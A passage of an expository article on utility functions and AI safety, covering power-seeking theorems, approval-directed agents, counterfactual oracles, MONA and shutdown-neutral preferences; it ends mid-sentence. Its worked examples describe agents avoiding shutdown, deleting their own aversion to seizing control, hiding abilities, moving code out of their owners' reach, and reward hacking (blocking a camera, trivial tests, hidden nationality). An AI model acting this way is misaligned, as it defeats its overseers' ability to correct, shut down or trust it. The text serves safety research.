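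"Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning" (2017) tested agents in a simulated building with four rooms, where they collected objects on the way to a goal. The rewards for three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of agents using another method that also reused old policies, and those agents earned about twice as much as agents that learned from scratch. In a second experiment, a robot arm trained to reach 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8.

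The rules stayed the same in all of these tests. If it starts to rain at the first fork, the correct features for the cut become (0.5, 1). A robot with weights (10, 0) that still uses (0.9, 1) values the cut at 9 instead of 5. It therefore takes the cut when it should take the road, which is worth 6.

With a rulebook, an engineer could correct the 0.9 in one place and recalculate. Successor features have no single place to correct, because each entry adds up everything that follows. If it rains only at the second fork, the cut there is on time with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the features stored at the first fork for cutting twice change from (1.8, 2) to (1.4, 2), even though nothing at the first fork has changed. Correcting those features would also not be enough for weights (10, 0), because cutting twice is no longer the best policy for them.

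ψ therefore summarises what the rules imply for particular policies, which the agent learned while pursuing particular goals, and does not record the rules themselves. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) deals with changed rules by treating successor features from the old environment as noisy measurements of those in the new one. This avoids some relearning when the two environments are similar, but the agent still needs data from the new one.

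### Recovering the rules from a policy

Many learning systems just map situations to actions, without storing a rulebook or successor features. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a system must still have learned the rules if it can achieve enough different goals.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, and it receives a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the fork, taking the cut and then arriving on time, and the depth n is the number of sub-goals. The agent may also have a choice between several sequences. Its failure rate is δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

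probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible probability of success

Richens and colleagues extract a probability by offering the agent a bet on its own future. Suppose a gardener replants the flower bed after each trip, and we want to know how often the cut gets the robot there on time. We give the robot this goal: "Take the cut ten times. Either flash your left light first and arrive on time at most k times, or flash your right light first and arrive on time more than k times." The robot can't influence whether it arrives on time, so its best choice is to flash the light that matches the likelier outcome.

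We repeat the question with different values of k. With a true probability of 0.9, the chance of at most 8 successes in ten is 0.26, and the chance of at most 9 is 0.65. A perfect agent flashes right for k up to 8 and switches to left at k = 9, the median number of successes. The estimate is (k − ½)/10 at the switch, or 0.85, and with a hundred crossings it would be 0.895. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might not switch until k = 10, because at k = 9 the worse side still has more than half the chance of the better one. Its estimate would be 0.95.

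The general bound on the error is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. A hundred crossings make a goal of depth 201. For P = 0.9, the error is then at most 0.03 for a perfect agent and about 0.095 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have learned the rules fairly accurately if it can keep up that level on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, so the agent might not know that the event can happen at all.

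Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
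| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the rules with a low average error. Using deeper goals eventually stops reducing the error, presumably because the remaining error comes from what the agent itself hasn't learned. These agents already planned with an explicit learned model, although the method had no access to it. The experiments show that questions about goals can recover an agent's existing model, but they don't test the more surprising claim about systems built without one.

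The result doesn't extend to myopic agents, which in this setting pursue only goals that their next action must achieve. Such an agent needs to know which action is best for each goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed. A robot that takes the cut to improve its chance of arriving on time would do the same whether that chance was 0.9 with the cut and 0.6 without it, or 0.3 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy puts no limit on any single transition probability, because the probabilities might be the same for all actions, in which case every choice is optimal.

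Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. It also describes a limit for agents that don't see the whole state. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the policy. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks, and certifies the recovered model one transition at a time.

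This theorem recovers the real rules because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, whereas Savage's theorem finds beliefs that fit an agent's choices, whether or not those beliefs are true. If we assume instead that the agent's actions are nearly optimal given its own beliefs, the same questions recover those beliefs. In both cases the questioner has to know the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and the rules, but the policy alone isn't enough to recover both the goal and the rules.

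### Handing over the values

Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains the rules. They don't claim that the agent uses them to plan or stores them in a part that an engineer could replace. Their method also requires changing the goal while everything else stays fixed. A system trained on a single reward function has no input for a goal, and its aims and its knowledge of the rules may be spread through the same network.

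One practical reason to expect such mixing is that nobody can write down a utility for every state of a large world model. A model that tracks 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Designers instead supply something shorter, such as rewards during training, and the system has to work out the rest. What it learns about values then depends on how it represents the world, and the reverse can also happen. In one version of the four-room experiment, the agent learned its own features from the first 20 tasks by trying to predict their rewards. If none of those tasks had given a reward or a penalty for crushed tulips, the agent would have had no reason to learn a feature for them, and a designer who later cared about tulips would have had no tulip feature to weight.

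A function can be short even if its domain is enormous. U2 needs only two weights, however many states the robot can tell apart, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is usually much more succinct than a policy. A short function is easy to specify when the designer and the machine share its terms. With a learned model, the designer can set the weight to −5, but the machine has to learn what "damaged" means. If it learned this from tulips in dry weather, it may not recognise a bed it has churned into mud as damaged.

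Designers can also specify values one goal at a time, using a goal-conditioned agent. They then don't need a complete utility function, but the agent has no preference about anything the goal leaves out. A robot whose only goal is to reach the customer on time cuts across the flower bed in dry weather, as it did with U1.

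## Utility over states, histories or actions, 2014 to 2026

A designer who worries about leaving something out of a goal could score the robot's actions instead of their results. U3 does this crudely. It gives 1 for taking the road whatever happens to the parcel, so a robot with U3 is of little use when the bridge is down. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more flexible version that replaces the fixed score with a person's opinion of each action.

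### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's design has a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. At each step Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the rule is to pick the action a that maximises

V(a) = the extent to which the operator would consider a to be a good action, upon reflection

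The alternative is to write a utility function U for outcomes and build an agent that maximises it. In chess, such an agent makes winning moves even if Hugh can't see why they are good. Arthur makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, so it can play no better than the weaker of the two. Christiano hoped to improve both together, with each new version of the agent working under a slightly more capable overseer. He also expected mistakes to do less harm with Arthur. If Hugh is tired and rates carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from him.

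Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if Arthur drives across, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh could instead rate the detour 0.995 when the bridge would have held, since a detour wastes only a little time. The detour's expected rating is then 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.99505, so Arthur takes it.

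V takes an action and returns a number, as U3 does, but it is not a consequence-agnostic utility, because Hugh rates actions by what he thinks they will lead to. If he cares only about punctuality, he rates the cut above the road in dry weather and below it in rain. Arthur differs from an ordinary maximiser because he chooses by Hugh's rulebook instead of his own. If Arthur knows that the flower bed has turned to mud, and Hugh wouldn't find this out however long he thought, Arthur still takes the cut and arrives late.

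An agent that depends on someone's opinion might try to change it. Christiano answered that Arthur's choice could affect its rating in two ways, by being the action that Hugh rates or by changing how Hugh gives ratings, and that Arthur should care only about the first. One critic imagined a computer powerful enough to show a simulated Hugh every possible plan, and argued that some description of a plan would probably brainwash him into approving it. Christiano replied that this danger comes from searching through whole sequences of actions, and that Hugh should be smarter than whatever process proposes the actions. The design's safety therefore depends heavily on how hard Arthur searches.

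### The twitching robot

Approval-directed agents are an option only if a powerful AI doesn't have to pursue goals. Many people in AI safety thought it had to, because of what they call coherence arguments. These combine theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's with the claim that an agent that breaks their axioms can do better by its own standards. They reasoned that a very intelligent agent shouldn't make mistakes of this kind that humans could spot, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and that such a maximiser will pursue its goal at everyone else's expense.

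In 2018 Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to the last step. Take any policy at all, and define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent with this policy scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can score more. The construction works even for a robot that only twitches. The same construction made any pattern of choice count as maximisation when outcomes recorded both the option chosen and the alternatives.

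The twitching robot can satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In a world without chance, they require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and the robot can rank its own twitching history first. Shah suggests treating the theorem as a way to describe choices more briefly. With 10 outcomes there are 45 pairs, so listing the choice from each pair takes 45 entries, but a ranking of the 10 outcomes is enough to describe a consistent chooser. When the options are lotteries over those outcomes, there are infinitely many pairs, but 10 utilities still describe every choice. The theorem doesn't determine which outcome has the highest utility.

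Shah thought people would probably build agents with goals. He claimed that this prediction rests on facts about people and how they make machines, and that anyone who argues for it has to supply those facts.

### Simplicity, resources and usefulness

A machine has to fit inside the world, which limits how much it can store. Suppose a robot receives one of ten observations at each step. After 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of observations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine can store a separate, arbitrary action for each sequence, so it has to treat many histories alike. Basing utility only on the current state is a natural way to do that.

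This excludes nearly all the utility functions that Shah's formula allows, but not the one for twitching, because a random number generator wired to some motors is about as simple as a robot can get. Ronny Fernandez's reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, therefore takes a different approach. It accepts that maximising some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed, but argues that if it is a good idea to model something as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to whoever does so. This is a good idea for a chess program, because "it wants to win" helps to predict moves nobody has seen yet, but not for the twitching robot, because nobody could write down its utility function without already knowing exactly what it will do. The argument seems right, although it leaves open which future machines will be worth modelling this way.

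A second reply concerns resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares about an agent that moves resources between separate regions of its world. If the agent's utility doesn't depend on what happens in a region, and it can use that region's resources to achieve more elsewhere, it will strip the region, along with anyone who lives there. The theorem assumes that more resources would let the agent achieve more. A robot whose goal is to twitch as many times as possible satisfies this assumption, so it should collect batteries and keep people away from its off switch. The random twitcher may behave identically until someone tries to switch it off, but it doesn't satisfy the assumption, because if it breaks down and stops, Shah's formula gives it maximum utility for stopping at that moment.

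The third reply is that nobody wants a robot that just twitches. Customers pay for results, and developers usually train AIs for results too. An AI could in principle enjoy paying a trader to swap its goods in a circle, as Maurice might with his holidays, but training that rewards it for ending up with more money would soon remove the habit. Shah can agree with all of this, because the reply draws the missing premise, that the agent cares about outcomes, from the way people train machines.

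In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace defends a position between Shah and his opponents. She grants that an agent that pays to end up where it started may be getting what it wants, like an airline passenger with a return ticket. The twitcher, she writes, might be a creature "who cares about whole delicate histories and relationships". But she argues that there can be a force toward goal-directed behavior even if it doesn't determine how every agent ends up behaving. A machine with a few aims and many unrelated habits has a reason to remove the habits that obstruct those aims, and nothing comparable pushes the other way. This pressure doesn't affect the pure twitcher because it has no aims.

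### Types of utility function

A framework from 2021 called Cartesian world models makes it easier to state what each of these agents cares about. "Cartesian" refers to the boundary it draws between an agent and its environment, as Descartes drew one between mind and body. The framework starts from a decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. It removes the reward function and the discount factor, then adds the agent's own internal states. This leaves four kinds of thing, which are environmental states e, observations o, internal states i and actions a. Four functions connect them:

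- execute(e, a) gives the next environmental state, e′.
- observe(e′, a) gives the next observation, o.
- orient(o, i) gives the agent's next internal state.
- decide(i) gives the agent's action.

The first three can involve chance, and together they make up the rulebook. The fourth is the agent's policy. A utility function can score any combination of the four kinds of thing at each time step t, and the agent maximises the expected sum of the scores.

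| What the function scores | Example | How the agent could get a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental states | A machine that counts the paperclips in existence | Make paperclips |
| Observations | A mail sorter that values its sensor reading | Tamper with the sensor |
| Internal states | An agent that values feeling content | Rewire itself |
| Actions | A twitcher | Twitch |
| Internal states and actions | A program that values a different answer to each question | Give the matching answer |

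An agent's behavior seldom shows which type of utility function it has. For example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality because she cares about the real world. Everything she does would also fit a longer description, in which she cares only about her observations and assigns an enormous penalty to seeing the simulator's door. In some very small worlds, though, behavior can rule out a type. If the whole environment is a single switch, and an agent that never rates two states equally keeps flipping it, the agent can't value only the switch's position, because it would eventually leave the switch in the position it preferred.

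The framework also allows utilities over the functions themselves. For example, an agent might value a decision rule by how closely its answers match what a careful person would say, averaged over the questions it expects to receive. This utility could give the agent a reason to hide its abilities, even though it seems to ignore what the answers do to the world. The questions people ask depend on how able they think the agent is, so an agent that appeared less able would get easier questions and a better average.

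### Why scoring actions is not enough

An agent whose utility function scores only actions may still need to take consequences into account, because one action can affect which actions it can take later. Suppose a robot gets 1 for each twitch and has ten steps left. Normally it should twitch at every step, for a total of 10. But suppose an engineer is in the room for the first step only and will switch the robot off for good if she sees it twitch. The robot should then wait one step and twitch nine times, for a total of 9, because twitching at once would bring a total of only 1.

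| Twitcher | First action | Nobody watching | Engineer watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up ten steps | Twitch | 10 | 1 |
| Adds up ten steps | Wait | 9 | 9 |
| Counts only the present step | Twitch | 1 | 1 |
| Counts only the present step | Wait | 0 | 0 |

The first robot chooses differently when the environment's rules change, so its utility function is not consequence-agnostic, even though the function does not refer to the engineer, the switch or anything else outside the robot. The second robot is myopic and twitches under both sets of rules.

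Shah's formula has the same gap. If some actions would end the run early, an agent that adds up its scores may get a higher total by departing from the policy that the formula was supposed to explain. We can close the gap by giving the agent 0 for the rest of the run after its first departure. The waiting robot then gets nothing for its nine later twitches, so twitching has the higher total again, 1 against 0.

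Impatience can have the same effect. With a discount factor γ, twitching at once under the engineer's eye is worth 1, and waiting is worth

γ + γ² + … + γ⁹

At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth about 5.5, so the robot waits. At γ = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.998, so the robot twitches. No rulebook could make waiting the better choice for a twitcher with γ = 0.5, because its later scores always add up to less than 1. But this depends on there being only two scores. If a nod is worth 0.9, the robot would rather nod now and twitch afterwards (0.9 + 0.998 = 1.898) than twitch now and be switched off.

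Approval can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Hugh would give Arthur 1 for allowing a shutdown, 0 for resisting it, and 0.8 for each of the ten useful jobs Arthur could do after resisting. An agent that maximised its total approval would resist, because resisting earns 8 points and allowing the shutdown earns 1. Christiano's rule is to take the action that Hugh rates highest now, so Arthur would allow the shutdown.

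### Which utilities favour keeping options open

Staying switched on helped the ten-step twitcher, and people worried about AI expect it to help agents with nearly any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized this expectation in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proving that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, the best policies for most reward functions seek power over the environment. Alex Turner then worked out how far the result depends on what the utility function scores.

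In a small example of the effect, a machine first chooses to stay on or switch itself off, and then presses one of three buttons. If the machine is on, the buttons turn a lamp red, green or blue. If it is off, the lamp stays dark whichever button it presses.

Suppose someone gives each of the four final states a random utility, drawn in the same way for each, with no ties. Each state is equally likely to be best. The machine must stay on to reach three of them, so staying on is the better choice in 3/4 of cases. Now suppose they instead give a random utility to each of the six sequences of actions, such as "stay on, press the second button" and "switch off, press the second button". Three sequences begin with staying on and three with switching off, so staying on is better in only 1/2 of cases.

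With three rounds of button presses after the first choice, a third possibility separates from the other two.

| What the random utility scores | Possibilities if on | Possibilities if off | Chance that staying on is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final colour of the lamp | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Sequence of colours | 27 | 1 | 27/28 |
| Sequence of actions | 27 | 27 | 1/2 |

Turner found the same order in general. Utilities over histories of observations tend strongly to favour keeping options open, utilities over states tend to do so moderately, and utilities over histories of actions and observations have no such tendency in a world without chance. His argument doesn't need independent random draws, because it considers every rearrangement of a utility function's values. The four values of any utility function over the lamp states can be arranged in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest value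 on a state that requires staying on.

The environment's rules matter here as well as the utility function. If the lamp had a battery-powered display showing the number of the last button pressed, even when the machine was off, there would be three final states either way and the pull would disappear. More generally, anything that records the agent's actions in what it later observes makes the case in the second row of the table behave like the case in the third.

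In one experiment, a chess program used a random evaluation function, which scored positions without regard to who was winning, and played against itself at different search depths. The versions that searched deeper still beat the others. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest random number, so their pieces tended to have more available moves, which helps in winning at chess.

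This does not make utilities over action sequences safe. Half of the random ones still favour staying on, and an agent that maximised a typical one would appear to twitch at random. Designers also don't choose utility functions at random, and they usually want ones about results. In 2023 Turner called his finding about domains correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. He had come to think that it treated rewards as an agent's goals, when in practice they mostly serve to adjust a network during training. It also assumed perfectly optimal agents, which his follow-up work did not.

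### Power without a known goal

Tarsney asks how much we can predict about an agent if we know only that it maximises expected utility over final outcomes. He works with finite decision trees and represents ignorance about the agent's goals with a random utility function. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to get a given utility, that no range of utility functions is impossible, and that the agent is almost certain to care about something.

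In the simplest of Tarsney's four senses, an agent has more power if it can bring about every lottery it could before and some others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. With some idealisation, survival usually increases power in this sense, since a surviving agent could get the same results as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Free information also increases power, because the agent can always ignore it.

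Most real choices remove some options and add others, and no general measure of power can rank them all. Tarsney's proof of this uses two positions. With four outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out one outcome, which makes the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Agent | First position | Second position |
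|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad result, and the other agent wants a better chance of the one good result. We can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose without knowing which kind it is. This uncertainty matters less if the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is close to the best position for both kinds. Tarsney thinks the theory would be much less useful in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and uses a lot of resources.

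His results leave out agents with preferences about their own actions. An agent might dislike seizing power so strongly that no gain would make it do so, and then no kind of power would attract every agent. But Tarsney suspects that the weaker conclusion may still hold. If we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to have a built-in liking for power as a dislike of it, so the usefulness of power could still make it more likely to seek power on balance.

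We can check this with the lamp machine by giving its four final states independent utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A coin toss then adds k to the value of staying on for heads, or subtracts k for tails. With k = 0, staying on is better in 3/4 of cases. With k = 0.5, it is better in about 98% of cases after heads and 27% after tails, which averages to 5/8. Once k reaches 1, the coin toss alone determines which option is better, so the figure is 1/2. Tarsney's suspicion is therefore correct here as long as preferences about actions are weaker than the largest possible difference between outcomes.

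### Preferences about the future and about everything else

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued since 2021 that this missing category deserves more attention. He distinguishes preferences about future states from all other preferences. Preferences about future states concern the world after the agent has finished acting, especially long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens while the agent is acting.

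"Humans will end up in control" is a preference about the future. An AI with only that preference could take control for fifty years, rearrange the world, and hand it back. That wouldn't satisfy "humans will stay in control", which is about the whole period. Byrnes thinks people want humans to stay in control when they ask for an AI they can correct or switch off, and that a pure preference about future states can't express this.

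Byrnes originally called the second category "preferences over trajectories", and changed the name because readers found it confusing. Some objected that a whole course of events is still a set of consequences in the physical world. They also pointed to Turner's results, in which utilities over histories of observations produced the strongest pull toward seeking power. This is a fair objection to the hope of making an AI safe just by moving its utility function from states to histories. It doesn't refute Byrnes's narrower point, since "humans will stay in control" is one particular preference over histories and not a random one. Others complained that Byrnes was attributing to his opponents a view about future states that they had never held. They said a smart agent ranks whole possible worlds, including their pasts and futures, and its decision settles which of them is real.

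An AI will probably need some preferences about the future to be useful at all, but it is unclear whether its other preferences would last alongside them. In 2025 Byrnes described what he called the internal competition argument, according to which the AI's concern for future outcomes would prevail over its other preferences as it reflected on them.

Whether an AI's preference about outcomes would override its other preferences depends on the scope of those other preferences. Suppose an AI can achieve an outcome worth 10 if it seizes control and 6 if it doesn't, and it has an aversion of 5 to seizing control. Seizing control now is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the AI leaves people in charge. It could instead delete the aversion today and seize control tomorrow. If the aversion covers the AI's own seizures of power at any time, and the AI judges plans by its present utility function, this plan is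 still worth 5, and the AI has no reason to delete the aversion. But if the aversion covers only what the AI does at the present step, the plan is worth 10, because deleting the aversion isn't a seizure of power and tomorrow's seizure carries no penalty today. The AI then has a reason to delete the aversion.

### Copying a reference agent

A recent proposal tries to keep the abilities of an outcome-driven agent while attaching the utility to actions. It starts from a reference agent, A, a trading program that wants only profit. A second agent then gets this utility:

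U(s, a) = 1 if A would choose action a in state s, and 0 otherwise

The second agent can trade exactly as well as A, even though its utility function has no term for money. An agent that copies can therefore be as competitive as the designer likes, which answers the complaint that an agent with preferences over actions is useless. The designer can also add rules, such as giving the agent a utility of 1 for copying A whenever A's choice would be legal, and 1 for making no trade whenever it wouldn't be.

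But what A would choose depends on what A expects. Suppose A expects a profit of 3 from buying a share, a loss of 3 from selling it, and nothing from waiting. A buys, so the copier gets 1 for buying. Then the government announces a tax that turns the expected profit on buying into a loss of 1. A now waits, and the copier's 1 moves from buying to waiting. If we write out U in full, A's rulebook is inside it:

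U(s, a) = 1 if a maximises Σ P_A(o | s, a) × profit(o), and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, and P_A is A's estimate of their probabilities. The copier is indifferent to its own forecasts. If it alone had heard about the tax, it would still buy. But it can ignore consequences only because A has already reasoned about them, much as Arthur relied on Hugh. The rule about legality has a similar gap. Whether an order counts as market manipulation can depend on its effect on the price, so the program that judges legality needs a rulebook too.

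A copier that adds up its scores over ten days has the same incentive problem as the twitcher. If copying A today would lead the firm to shut the copier down, it scores 1 for copying A today and 9 for behaving differently today and copying A on the other nine days. The design therefore needs a myopic copier, or one that earns no more points once it fails to copy A.

In practice, a firm could train A first and then train a second system to imitate it within limits. This might require two expensive training runs instead of one, and A would have to exist. According to the proposal, the method doesn't help if A is powerful enough to do serious harm before anyone has copied it, and is mainly for systems at about human level.

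The same proposal includes restricting what an agent can do. A chess program that considers only legal moves won't insult its opponent or hack the tournament's computer, however well it plays. This is mostly true of existing programs, but the list of allowed actions may not cover everything that running the program does. Searching for a move uses memory. When a computer runs out, its operating system may close other programs to free memory, and the chess program can then search further and play better. If the program learned how to search by trial and error, it could learn to fill the memory early in the game. It would then be causing other programs to shut down while playing only legal chess moves and having no representation of those programs.

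A copier could do something similar without an accident. Turner found no tendency to keep options open among random utilities over sequences of actions. The copier's utility is also defined over actions, but it isn't random. The copier gets 1 for buying more computing power if A would buy it expecting to benefit later, and 1 for moving its code to a server its owners can't reach if A would do that and no added rule forbids it.

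## Agents designed to disregard some consequences, 2017 to 2026

An agent that copies another takes on all of that agent's aims. Other designs let a system model the world as fully as it can, but stop one part of what it predicts from affecting its reward, choices or training. That part might be how people react to an answer, what happens after the present step, or when somebody switches the system off.

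### Oracles scored on answers nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. It still affects the world, because people act on its answers. If an oracle is rewarded for accurate profit forecasts and investors trust it, it can earn the reward by choosing a forecast that comes true because investors act on it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume something worse, that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release the oracle, and that a free oracle gets the highest possible reward. Their remedy is to hide a few answers, chosen at random, from everyone. When that happens, an automatic system waits to see how the question turns out and scores the hidden answer. In every other case the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

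R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, and o is the answer. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². The oracle's expected reward is therefore

P(hidden) × E[S(F, o) | hidden]

The first factor is a constant, so it can't affect which answer is best, much as p dropped out of Armstrong's utility indifference. In the second factor, nobody reads o, so o can't influence F. The best answer is therefore the value of F that the oracle expects if nobody reads it. The oracle may know how readers would react, but their reactions never affect its score.

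Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies' profits range from 0 to 25. If people do read it, a company makes 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 instead makes 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast.

| Published forecast | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
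| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

An oracle scored on its published forecasts would forecast 10.5, the solution of o = 4.2 + 0.6o. That forecast is exactly right, and publishing it raises the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. In the experiment, a small neural network's error on hidden answers fell to zero during training, while its error on published answers did not.

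The oracle is therefore right about a world in which nobody consulted it, which is a drawback for an investor but useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acts on them. Suppose the chance of a serious accident at a junction this month is 0.4, or 0.05 if a repair crew comes, and the crew comes only if the published forecast is at least 0.2. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 0.4, so the crew comes and there is probably no accident.

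The design works only for questions that an automatic system can check. Checking an answer about a medical treatment, for example, requires someone to try the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. The checking system must also be impossible to manipulate. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first oracle should forecast what happens when they read the second one's answer. In the company example, if the second oracle is going to publish 6, the first should forecast 7.8 instead of 6.

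Hiding answers also makes training slow, because the oracle learns only from the hidden ones. If one answer in a hundred stays hidden, 1,000 training examples require 100,000 questions. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides answers only in the planning world, the model in which the system works out what to say. Users can then read every answer, but a forecast can be no more accurate than the system's model of a world where nobody reads it.

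### MONA

A counterfactual oracle never has to take a second step, but the agents in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) do. The paper addresses reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designer would reject if she understood it. It focuses on hacks that need at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and exploiting the gap later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these hacks because it gives the first step credit for the rewards that follow.

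MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent learns to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count. The idea is close to Christiano's approval-directed agents, but Farquhar and colleagues turned it into a training method and tested it.

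One of their test environments is a grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent is meant to push one block into the hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees the block fall. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can get both blocks into the hole. Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 30. The total reward is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the intended route and 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 for the other, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours blocking the camera.

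Now suppose the overseer's approval of each move equals the reward an honest agent could still get after it. A step towards the hole leaves 9 steps to go and gets an approval of 0.91, while a step towards blocking the camera leaves 11 and gets 0.89. Both moves have an immediate reward of -0.01, so an agent trained with MONA heads for the hole. The agent might know what blocking the camera would allow, but that part of its rulebook affects its training only if the overseer takes it into account.

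The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps.

| Task | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Writes correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passes them | Earns less reward, but writes better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewrite | Hides the nationality in the rewrite | Decides without using nationality |
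| Push one of two blocks into the hole | Blocks the camera and pushes in both | Pushes in one |

Both methods used the same rewards. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The ordinary agents learned to avoid the penalty and still scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed about the same. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the rewrite described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's.

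The overseer's forecast replaces the part of the rulebook that MONA cuts off. The shaping bonuses discussed earlier act as a first guess that experience can correct, but in MONA no later reward corrects the overseer's approval. If her forecasts are perfect, the agent learns an optimal policy. If she forecasts what an expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But it won't learn a brilliant plan whose first step looks pointless to her. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move, known as move 37, that top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA would have difficulty producing such a move, and they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

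An overseer who tries to improve her forecasts by watching what actually happens may end up approving the hack. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen copy of the model. The hack came back because the agent learned to produce rewrites whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality. A prediction market carries a similar risk, since traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the hack. At the extreme, an overseer who plays out every action in the real world and bases approval on the final reward has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

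MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that lists the expected outputs or persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. It doesn't guarantee that longer hacks won't occur either, because the agent might stumble on the first half of one or might have picked up a goal from another part of its training. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the reward for planning a longer hack.

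### Preferences only between histories of the same length

In 2025 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed an agent that, unlike a myopic one, can plan any distance ahead but disregards how likely it is to be switched off early. His condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines it as having a preference between two histories only if they are the same length. Such an agent can prefer delivering ten parcels by evening to delivering nine by evening, but it has no preference between either outcome and being switched off at noon after delivering four.

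Thornley proved that POST, together with some further conditions on choice under uncertainty, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over lengths. We can write the value of an action as

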